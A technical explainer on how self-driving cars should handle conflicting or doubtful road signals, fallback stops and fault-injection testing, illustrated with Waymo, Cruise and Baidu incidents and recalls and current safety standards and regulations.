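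Apollo's caution can leave it stuck, because its watch list makes it wait for earlier arrivals to leave. If someone left a bicycle standing at another lane's stop line and the software put it on the list, the car might wait indefinitely, even if the detector was completely right about the bicycle and its position.

The one-sided rule offers no protection here, because everything the attacker does makes the car slower. The planner also needs a limit on how long one piece of evidence can delay the car. A fake stop sign is fairly easy to handle, since the car can stop, check for traffic and continue. For a car traveling at 15 m/s, braking at 3 m/s², waiting two seconds and accelerating back at 2 m/s² adds about eight seconds to the trip. The bicycle needs a similar limit, so that the planner stops yielding to an object that hasn't moved for some time and lets the car creep forward while watching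 for movement.

A fake red light is harder to handle, because the car can't safely assume that a long red is fake. It needs other evidence, such as a map with no signal at that location or a view from a second angle that shows the light is a picture on a wall.

A fake sign on a busy road can stop hundreds of cars in a day, so even short delays add up. A fleet could warn later cars about a suspected fake, but the warning would make those cars less cautious, so it needs corroboration too. Otherwise an attacker could use false warnings to make the fleet ignore a real stop sign.

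## When signals conflict and what to do in doubt

Road signals can conflict even when the car has detected all of them correctly. A traffic light can be green above a lane that road workers have closed with cones, an officer can wave cars through a red light, and a map can show a junction as it was before last week's roadworks. The planner must choose which instruction to follow and what to do while the right choice is uncertain.

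### Which source has authority

German law explicitly ranks traffic instructions. Directions from police officers override everything else, traffic lights override priority signs, and signs override default rules such as giving way to the right. Temporary yellow lane markings override white ones. Many other countries have a similar order, though a developer has to check the law in each. The table extends the German order to the other sources a car uses.

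| Source | What it overrides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Officer or other authorised person directing traffic | Everything below | A release from that person, or evidence that the signals are back in control |
| Cones, barriers and temporary signs | Any signal, permanent sign or marking that would send the car into the closed area | The workers remove the equipment and reopen the lane |
| Traffic signal | Priority signs at the same junction | The signal goes dark or workers cover it |
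| Permanent sign | Default rules | The road authority removes or covers it |
| Prior map | Nothing by itself, because it only records the other sources | A newer survey or a reliable sighting |

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, counts a school bus's signs and lights as traffic control devices, along with road signs and lane markings. The planner should therefore treat an extended stop arm as a legal instruction, not just as a clue to what the bus will do next.

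When two sources conflict, the planner can work through three steps:

1. Find the highest-ranking source that applies to the car's lane and intended movement.
2. Check how old that instruction is and whether anything since then suggests that it has ended.
3. If doubt remains, compare the costs of the two possible errors.

Suppose a car's map shows a freeway lane as open, but its camera detects cones across it. On a given night, one lane in 500 is closed. The detector finds cones in 90% of closed lanes and falsely reports them in 1% of open ones, so the detection raises the probability of a closure from 0.2% to 15%. The lane is probably still open, but if entering a closed lane is 200 times as bad as needlessly staying out of an open one, the car should stay out whenever the probability of a closure exceeds 0.5%, as it does here.

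As with doubtful signs, an instruction to go needs stronger evidence than an instruction to stop. If someone in a reflective vest raises a hand, the car can stop before working out who the person is. If the same person waves the car through a red light, the car should wait until it has established that the person is directing traffic and gesturing to it.

### Graded responses

The planner also needs responses for signal conflicts it can't resolve immediately. In the table, "conflict area" means the part of the road where the car's path could cross someone else's.

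| Response | What should trigger it | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last restriction | The person or sign that imposed it disappears from view, or a lower-ranking source contradicts it | Evidence that the restriction itself has ended |
| Slow down | Sources disagree about something the car will soon reach | The sources agree, or the car reaches the last point where it can stop comfortably |
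| Stop before the conflict area | Doubt remains at that point | The way is clear, and the probability that the car must wait is below the threshold set by the costs |
| Ask remote assistance | A person could settle the question, and the car can wait safely | An answer that the car's own sensors support, or a time limit |
| Leave the lane | The car endangers or blocks others where it is, and has checked that its path to a better place is clear | The car is out of the traffic, or it detects something in its path and stops again |
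| Reach a minimal risk condition | The car has lost a function it needs, or nobody has resolved the doubt in time | A check confirms that it can drive on, or staff collect it |

The car doesn't have to go through these steps in order. A child running into the road calls for an immediate stop, and an approaching ambulance may require the car to leave its lane without waiting for remote assistance.

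### The school-bus recall

The December 2025 school-bus recall of 3,067 Waymo cars concerned an error in the condition for ending a stop. According to the filing with NHTSA, a yielding car could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and move out of the way too early.

A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predicted other road users' intentions. After this change, an existing feature that keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles began causing them to pass buses whose stop arms were still extended. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus and then passed it before the stop arm had retracted.

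Following the order of authority would have prevented this, because a legal duty to stay stopped outranks a general aim of keeping out of a bus's way. The stop arm was also strong evidence that the prediction was wrong, since a bus loading children isn't waiting for a gap in traffic. Waymo's update reached every affected car by 17 November and stopped the software from giving priority to moving in this situation.

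Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. But the Austin school district reported a 20th citation on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished the update, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Either at least eight of Austin's citations had another cause, or Waymo had not linked them to this fault. The district said Waymo refused its request to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses.

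The incident that prompted NHTSA's investigation may have involved a different fault. A Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, crossed in front of it near children getting off, and turned left around it. The stop arm was on the far side of the bus, so the car may not have had a clear view of it during the approach.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the count had reached 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January 2026. Because most of the incidents came after the update, NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry is a recall query, which examines whether a recall has fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.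 This is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time and a citation depends on someone recording the violation.

Waymo also says its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that Waymo's record is much worse than that of human drivers, perhaps by a factor of ten.

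Waymo's cars had about two dozen school-bus violations in half a school year, when human drivers at the older rate would have had about 5,000. Waymo's record is therefore better than that of human drivers only if its cars accounted for more than about 0.5% of encounters with stopped school buses. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each car has met a stopped school bus.

### A wrong answer from remote assistance

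In Austin on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus but drove on too early because a remote assistance worker gave a wrong answer about the bus's signals. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Four other vehicles passed the bus before the worker answered, and one more followed the Waymo car past it. The behaviour of other traffic was therefore poor evidence of what the law required.

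Suppose the car in Austin was 95% sure that the bus's signals were active (odds of 19 to 1), and that remote workers answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. A "No" from a worker divides the odds by 49, which lowers the probability that the signals are active to 28%. If passing an active bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting behind an inactive one, the car should still wait. For the answer alone to justify driving on, workers would have to misjudge fewer than about one in 19,000 active buses.

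Here too, a remote worker should be able to lift a restriction only if the car's own sensors agree. Under this rule, the car in Austin would have waited until it detected that the stop arms had retracted. The interface could also let workers answer "I can't tell", so that a worker with a poor view doesn't have to guess.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes a 2026 survey of seven companies that test or operate self-driving vehicles. All seven said their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its system "can also reject RA [remote assistance] suggestions if it deems it appropriate". The Austin case is a clear counterexample, although one case doesn't show how often the protection fails. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help.

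The senator's office asks whether a slow connection or a worker without a US driving licence contributed to the error in Austin. Both seem unlikely. The worker was in Michigan, and the Waymo workers who don't need a US licence are overseas. Waymo's average one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for its domestic workers and 250 for those overseas, and neither delay matters much when the car and the bus are both stationary.

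Delay matters more if the car is moving when it requests help from a remote worker. If the request and the reply each take 250 milliseconds to travel, a car moving at 15 m/s covers 7.5 metres in that time. If the worker needs five seconds to study the video, the car covers another 75 metres. The car should therefore slow down before requesting help, and plan to stop if no reply arrives in time.

### Slowing for a flood

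On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and defines the defect as slowing without stopping on higher-speed roads.

Slowing is a good first response because it gives the car more time to find out how deep the water is, but the car still has to stop if it can't find out. From 40 mph, stopping at 3 m/s² takes 53 metres, plus 9 metres for a response time of half a second. The car should therefore decide at least 62 metres before the water whether to stop, or closer if it has already slowed.

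The choice depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose driving into deep water has a penalty of 500 and stopping for a harmless puddle has a penalty of 5. If the probability of deep water is 10%, driving through slowly has an expected penalty of 50, compared with 4.5 for stopping. A planner that always responds to moderate doubt with moderate speed would make the wrong choice here. Slowing down for a possible pedestrian shortens the stopping distance and makes an impact less severe, but it helps much less when the car ends up in deep water.

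Waymo's interim remedy kept its cars away from places and weather with a higher risk of flooding. This means cars meet floodwater less often, but it doesn't change what they do when they reach it. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May. That month it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

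### Closed freeway lanes

Detection errors and wrong priorities both led to the construction-zone recall of June 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs in April and drove past them into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures.

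On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The filing doesn't identify the other hazards, but suppose a car is approaching a slow lorry and the coned-off lane beside it looks empty. If the planner counts the closed lane as free space, moving into it will look safer than staying behind the lorry. The planner should assume that workers or machinery may be in the closed lane, and brake behind the lorry.

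The Phoenix closures were planned, so the cars did not have to depend on seeing the signs. A current closure notice from the road authority could have overridden the map before the cars reached the ramps. Waymo's remedy included operational changes to identify planned closures, better recognition, a higher priority for construction zones, and lower speeds where a car might be in one. Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

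On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were conducting a traffic break, driving slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Potter (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it. A planner that treats the police vehicles as ordinary slow traffic will look for a way around them, even if the car detects every one.

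California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway service everywhere. On 19 November it filed another recall, covering cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, according to The Straits Times. Waymo had not finished the remedy and reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

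Continuing in the closed lane is a separate failure from entering it. Once a car has evidence that it is in a work zone, it should slow down enough that it could stop for a worker who steps out from behind a machine, and leave through the first opening it has confirmed is clear. Stopping abruptly could put it in the path of a construction vehicle, and speeding up to leave sooner endangers the workers.

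### Moving too soon after a crash

A stopped car can also do harm by moving to a place that seems safer. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the robotaxi began to pull out of the lane about 0.05 seconds later. It reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres).

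The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) says the manoeuvre was meant to reach a minimal risk condition. The car had requested remote assistance, but 0.05 seconds is shorter than the one-way delay of any link in the senator's survey, so no answer could have arrived before the car moved.

Part of the woman's legs was visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not recognise that she was trapped or that her body was making the wheels slip. It needed a rule that didn't depend on recognising her. A person last detected in front of the car and not detected since may be underneath it, so after any contact that could involve a person, the car should stay still until it or someone else has established where that person is.

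A Waymo car stopped in its lane after it hit a child in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child, who had minor injuries, got up and walked to the kerb. A remote assistance worker called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived, according to the NTSB.

### When the stopped car is the hazard

Staying still is much more dangerous in fast traffic. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. Some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Local media reported that some people were stuck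 for nearly two hours, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

Police reported no injuries and attributed the stoppage to a system failure. A commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), claims that the cars lost contact with their cloud platform, which triggered a strategy of stopping in place, and that several rear-end collisions followed. This explanation remains unconfirmed because Baidu had still not published the cause by September, a month after service partly resumed, according to FintecDaily (2026).

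If it is correct, the cars stopped for the wrong reason. Losing the remote link doesn't disable a car's cameras, lidar or brakes, so an otherwise working car can drive slowly to a shoulder or the next exit. At 30 km/h, it would reach an exit 1 km away in two minutes. A car that has lost its view of the road may have to stop at once. The minimal risk condition should therefore depend on which function has failed.

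When a robotaxi stops in a fast lane, following drivers have little room for error. At 80 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 74 metres to stop. If a lorry hides the robotaxi and changes lanes 50 metres before reaching it, the driver behind the lorry can't stop in time.

The US companies in the senator's survey face a similar problem. Several said their cars are often designed to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off the road, when they can't communicate with remote assistance in time. This is better than stopping in a lane, but a network failure could leave a whole fleet needing roadside space at once. A mandatory Chinese standard, in its final draft in June 2026, would require a car's onboard system to handle the loss of remote assistance, according to ifeng.

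Stopped robotaxis can also delay help for other people. After a shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026 in which three people died, a driverless Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. Sedmík wrote for the Czech site Mobify that the ambulance had to take another route and a police officer drove the car into a garage. Firefighters reported up to five more Waymo cars in the way nearby. Baron noted in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that robotaxis had repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco even before the blackout of December 2025.

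Sedmík reports that under California rules in force since July 2026, a company must respond to emergency services within 30 seconds. If emergency services order vehicles out of an area, the company's cars must leave within two minutes. A car that can move only after a remote worker has studied its surroundings could miss the two-minute limit if dozens of cars need help at once.

These incidents also show why Waymo's cars had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles. If Waymo had removed it after the school-bus violations, its cars might have blocked more ambulances. The software needs to distinguish a priority vehicle trying to pass from one signaling traffic to stop.

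### Stopping early or keeping traffic moving

The case for stopping early is that an unnecessary stop can usually be undone. If a car stops for a school bus that turns out to be inactive, it can drive on a few seconds later, but it may hit a child if it passes an active one. Stopping also gives the car time to gather evidence.

The argument for keeping traffic moving is that a stopped car does more harm the longer it stays, mostly to other people, such as drivers approaching from behind and patients waiting for an ambulance. The harm also grows when one fault stops many cars, because the blocked roads then keep staff from reaching them.

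The same calculation can cover both arguments. Suppose driving on has a 2% chance of causing harm with a penalty of 1,000, so the expected penalty is 20, and the uncertainty will probably clear within a minute. If stopping on a quiet street carries a penalty of 0.05 per second, a minute's wait adds up to 3 and the car should stop. In the middle lane of a ring road, where the penalty might be 5 per second, the same wait adds up to 300. The car should then look for a third option, such as continuing slowly to the shoulder, before considering driving on normally or stopping in the lane.

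That option exists only if the car still has somewhere to go, so before the car enters a tunnel, a ring road or a junction, the planner should check where it could stop. If the planner's confidence that the car can get through is already low, the car should wait at the entrance or take another route.

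## Testing whether the design is good enough

A detector, a tracker and a planner can each pass their own tests, and the car can still drive through a junction where it should stop. A system-level test measures what the whole car does. The most direct kind is fault injection, in which engineers alter the detector's reports before the planner receives them. They then know exactly what went wrong and can measure how the car responds.

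### Choosing and placing the faults

| Injected fault | Example settings | Weakness it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a real sign | For the whole approach, or until the car is 20 m from the line | The planner ignores a mapped sign unless the camera confirms it |
| Delay a sign | By 0.2, 0.5 or 1 second | Braking starts too late |
| Change its class | From stop sign to yield sign | The track loses its history, or the duty to stop disappears |
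| Add a false sign | Beside an open road, with a car behind | The car brakes hard for one unconfirmed report |
| Raise a score | From 0.4 to 0.95 | A single high score outweighs all other evidence |
| Lower a score | From 0.9 to 0.55 | The car brakes less because the score is lower |

The software should inject these faults before it applies the operating threshold. If it applies a threshold of 0.5 and then lowers a sign's score from 0.6 to 0.4, the sign stays on the list, although the real system would have discarded it. The software should also inject faults before the tracker, because faults injected later bypass the part of the system that handles missed frames.

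The timing of a fault matters as much as its size. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s normally detects a stop sign from 45 metres away, which gives it 30 frames at ten frames a second. If the test removes half the frames at random, a three-of-five rule still confirms the sign within the first second about 80% of the time. If it removes the first 15 frames, the car confirms the sign only 19.5 metres from the line and has to brake at 5.8 m/s². Real misses tend to come in blocks, so a test that drops frames at random is too easy.

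An end-to-end model has no list of signs to alter, so engineers have to change the images it receives, or replay the commands it gave on an empty road, as Bansal and colleagues did.

### A test plan in order

1. Replay recorded drives with each fault added. This quickly exposes software errors, but the recorded car follows its original path whatever the planner decides.
2. Run the faults in a closed-loop simulation. Each faulty run needs a matching run without the fault, so that the engineer can attribute any difference to it.
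3. Repeat the worst cases, and some ordinary ones, in a real car on a closed track at normal road speeds. Some runs should use physical faults, such as a covered sign or a poster.
4. Drive on public roads with a safety driver and no injected faults, to measure how often the faults occur naturally.

Six faults at three strengths, three speeds and three following distances make 162 combinations. Twenty variations of each bring the total to 3,240 runs, or 36 hours of simulated driving at 40 seconds per run.

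For every run, the engineer records traffic violations, the stopping position, the peak deceleration, needless stops and how long the car blocks others. The acceptable deceleration depends on how closely the vehicle behind is following. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h and the driver behind is one second back, a gap of about 14 metres. That driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 7 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s², the driver behind would need a gap of 21 metres to avoid hitting it, so they collide.

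The next table specifies one of these tests. The pass criteria are illustrative and don't come from any standard.

| Item | Missing stop sign at a mapped junction |
|---|---|
| Road | Side road joining a priority road, with a stop sign on the map and a visible stop line |
| Fault | Delete every report of the sign during the whole approach |
| Speeds | 30, 50 and 60 km/h |
| Car behind | None, 2 seconds behind, 1 second behind |
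| Cross traffic | None, or one car due to reach the junction at the same time |
| Runs | 17 for each of the 18 combinations, 306 in total, each at a different junction |
| Pass: violations (illustrative) | No collision, and no run in which the car crosses the line without stopping |
| Pass: stopping position (illustrative) | 0 to 2 m before the line |
| Pass: peak deceleration (illustrative) | At most 3.5 m/s² |
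| Pass: needless stops (illustrative) | None before the junction |
| Pass: time blocked (illustrative) | The car moves off within 5 seconds of the crossing road becoming clear |

The same software, with the same settings, has to pass both this test and one with a false sign, because a car that stops at every junction would pass the first and a car that ignores all signs would pass the second. For a false stop sign on an open road, the engineer might allow gentle slowing but fail any run with a peak deceleration above 3 m/s² or a delay of more than 10 seconds.

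A third version should delete the sign from the map as well. Requiring the car to stop at the line would then be too strict. It should approach slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. In the earlier calculation, that speed was 26 km/h for a view of 10 metres.

### Why detector accuracy is a poor substitute

Testing the detector alone takes much less work, because it needs only labelled images. But two detectors with the same accuracy per frame can affect driving differently. Suppose each processes 1,000 approaches of 30 frames and misses 300 frames, or 1%. If the first misses a single frame in each of 300 approaches, the tracker bridges every gap. If the second misses all 30 frames in ten approaches, a car without a map drives through ten junctions.

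The attack studies described earlier also found that a detector's misses don't directly predict what the car does. A low calibration error doesn't predict it either, because a missed sign has no score to calibrate.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

A planner-centric metric gives a perception error more weight the more it changes the planned path. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced one for three-dimensional object detection. It uses a learned planner that outputs a probability for each position the car might occupy in the next few seconds. The planner runs once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and the metric measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

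D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

pᵢ is the probability of position i with the true objects, and qᵢ is its probability with the detected objects. To simplify, suppose the planner has only two options, stopping or driving on, and gives stopping a probability of 95% when a stop sign is detected. If the detector misses the sign and the probability of stopping falls to 5%, D is 2.65. If the detector instead misses a parked car far from the path and the probability falls from 95% to 94%, D is 0.0009. An ordinary accuracy measure could count each error as one missed object.

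To check the metric, the researchers asked online workers to compare different detectors' output for the same scene. The workers agreed with the new metric significantly more often than with existing detection metrics. This shows that the new metric matches people's sense of which errors matter, but not that cars using a detector with a better score crash less often.

The metric also doesn't distinguish dangerous changes from annoying ones. If a false sign raises the probability of stopping from 5% to 95%, D is 2.65, the same as for the missed sign. An engineer who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false stop has to add that weighting separately.

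*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) includes such preferences in the measurement. It treats planning as choosing the action with the highest expected utility, and measures how perception errors change the utilities the planner compares. It also warns that every such metric depends on the planner, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner, which engineers should verify first.

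The warning is important for road signs because Autoware's map-based stop-line module produces the same plan whether or not the detector finds a mapped sign. With that planner, a detector that never detects stop signs could get a perfect score on a planner-centric metric at mapped junctions. Such a metric is therefore useful for choosing between detectors for a particular car, but it can't replace closed-loop tests.

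### How many approaches are enough

If a car fails at each approach with probability p, the chance that it completes n independent approaches without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Approaches without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
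| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

A single failure in 300 approaches raises the limit to 1.6%, and it takes about 470 approaches with only one failure to bring it back to 1%. The test can also reject a fairly good car. A car that fails on average once in 1,000 approaches has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300.

The 306 runs in the specified test give an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate, but this applies to the whole mix of conditions, not to each combination. For a car travelling at 60 km/h with another close behind and no cross traffic, 17 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 16%.

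These limits also hold only if the approaches are independent. If a car makes 300 approaches at ten junctions, and failure depends mostly on the junction's layout, the evidence is closer to that from ten approaches, for which the limit is 26%. Repeating an identical run in a simulator adds no evidence. A software change also weakens earlier results, because they came from the old version. Waymo's school-bus violations continued after the update meant to stop them, so a fix needs its own tests.

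Three million approaches on a track would take 27 years at 300 a day. Fault injection reduces the number by allowing engineers to test the detector and the fallback separately. In an earlier example, the detector missed one standing sign in 1,000 and the fallback failed after one miss in 100, so the car failed to yield at one sign in 100,000. Testing the whole system to confirm that rate would take about 300,000 approaches. Testing the two parts separately takes 3,000 ordinary approaches with no missed sign and 300 injected misses with no failure to yield. Each limit has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

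This shortcut works only if the injected misses occur in the same conditions as the real ones. Snow can hide a stop sign and the painted stop line together. If engineers inject all 300 misses on dry roads, where the line is visible, they will overestimate how well the fallback works.

### What simulation can and cannot add

Simulation makes large numbers of runs practical. Three million runs of 40 seconds add up to 3.8 years of driving, which 1,000 simulators working in parallel at normal speed could finish in a day and a half. Engineers can also simulate a motorcycle close behind the car, or a child stepping out, without endangering anyone.

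However, the result describes only the simulated world. If the simulator's brakes respond 0.2 seconds faster than the real ones, a simulated car braking from 15 m/s stops 3 metres shorter than a real one would in every run. More simulated runs won't reveal the error, but repeating a few of them on a track will. For this reason, *SoK* proposes a shared test platform, called PASS, that combines simulation with real vehicles. It also argues that results from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same scenarios and calculate the measures the same way.

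An end-to-end model trained on real video may behave differently when tested on computer graphics, so simulated tests need realistic images. Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, used a generative model to turn simulated traffic into realistic camera images. Their platform runs each piece of recorded traffic twice. The first run records the tested model's path. In the second, another vehicle follows one of 32 possible paths, selected by how plausible it is, how soon it would cause a collision and how smooth it is. The driving scores of the two tested models, UniAD and VAD, dropped sharply.

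The platform searches for difficult traffic, so the share of runs that fail isn't an estimate of the failure rate on ordinary roads. The platform also updates the tested model only twice a second. At 15 m/s the car moves 7.5 metres between images, so the test may miss a sign's disappearance if it lasts only 0.3 seconds. The image generator has controls for lane markings and surrounding objects, but a tester would need to add controls for road signs to test the faults described here.

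A simulator contains only the hazards that someone thought to include. Engineers can add last year's school-bus and blackout failures to the test set, but they need records from the road to discover failures they haven't anticipated.

### What the standards and rules require

Three published standards cover much of this work. Companies can follow them voluntarily, unless a law or contract makes them binding.

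ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a working detector missing a sign behind a branch. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger such failures, test the known ones, search for unknown ones and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so a poster designed to fool the detector may fall outside it.

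ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles, including their safety requirements, training data, testing and monitoring after release. A calibration requirement for a detector would fit naturally under this specification, but it prescribes no numerical limit.

UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. Koopman, whose views on the San Francisco blackout appeared earlier, led the original draft. The standard lists many hazards and faults for developers to consider, but it doesn't set a road test with a fixed pass mark.

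The United Nations rules take a similar approach. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The other, UN Regulation No. 185, sets conditions for approving vehicles and is still a draft. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

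The draft global regulation mainly requires that the system be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists what the proposal requires of manufacturers: a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads. A co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these measures than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to meeting records at GlobalAutoRegs.

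An amendment proposed in June (also listed by GlobalAutoRegs) would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation system. They would also have to describe how the car responds to failures, including through fallback operation and redundant or diverse systems. Separate draft guidance covers unreasonable disruption of traffic, so how long a car blocks others is a regulatory matter as well as a measure of comfort.

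The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles include traffic scenarios, criteria for judging simulation results, and a duty to report data from vehicles in use.

The United States has no federal standard for how an automated car should drive. NHTSA plans to identify "behavioral competencies" and assess them with objective, repeatable tests, according to its entry in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda. The entry schedules an initial request for public comment for October 2026. But The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), published on 19 November, doesn't list that request among the agency's recent actions. NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million industry partnership to develop the standards faster. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish them before the current presidential term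 ends, according to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*.

| Document | Missing or false signs | Uncertainty | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Yes, as conditions that can trigger a failure, but not cyberattacks | Yes, through limits of the sensors and algorithms | Yes, as one way to reduce risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Indirectly, as errors of an AI component | Yes, but with no set calibration limit | Yes, through monitoring and backup components |
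| UL 4600 | Through the hazards the safety case must cover | Yes, as part of the safety case | Yes, as part of the safety case |
| UN regulations | Indirectly, through scenarios and the duty to drive safely | Indirectly, through the safety case | Yes, for failure situations |
| NHTSA's planned standards | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |

NHTSA's October 2026 list of possible guidance chapters includes work zones, emergency responders and remote assistance. Neither missing signs nor perception uncertainty appears in any of the titles, though a chapter on testing methods or behavioural competencies could cover them.

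NHTSA's proposed change to the federal brake standard wouldn't fill the gap. For a driverless car, it would measure stopping distance from the moment the driving system transmits the braking command, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A car that recognises a stop sign two seconds late at 50 km/h travels 28 metres during the delay, and the test wouldn't count that distance. On the day it proposed the change, NHTSA also withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles.

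### Whether regulators should test exceptional situations

An opinion piece in Streetsblog argues that NHTSA should include exceptional situations in the new standards. Manufacturers would identify conditions in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions or temporary road layouts. They would show what the car does in each, including "what happens when its confidence drops". Remote workers would have defined powers, and regulators would know how the company logs their actions.

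The article starts by arguing that crash statistics don't capture every driving failure. It cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Robotaxis with that record could still pass stopped school buses or block an ambulance, because neither necessarily causes a crash.

Morrison wants objective standards so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets them. The main difficulty is that a developer can tune its software to a published test, such as one where every car faces the same missing sign at the same junction. A safety case leaves more room for unusual hazards, but makes it harder for a regulator to compare two companies or identify a clear failure.

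A regulator could publish the fault types and pass criteria in advance, then choose the junction, speed and timing at random on the day of the test. The manufacturer would know what the car has to do without knowing the exact conditions. Ten clean runs on a track would be compatible with a failure rate of 26%, so the regulator would also need the developer's fault-injection results and records of what happens on public roads.
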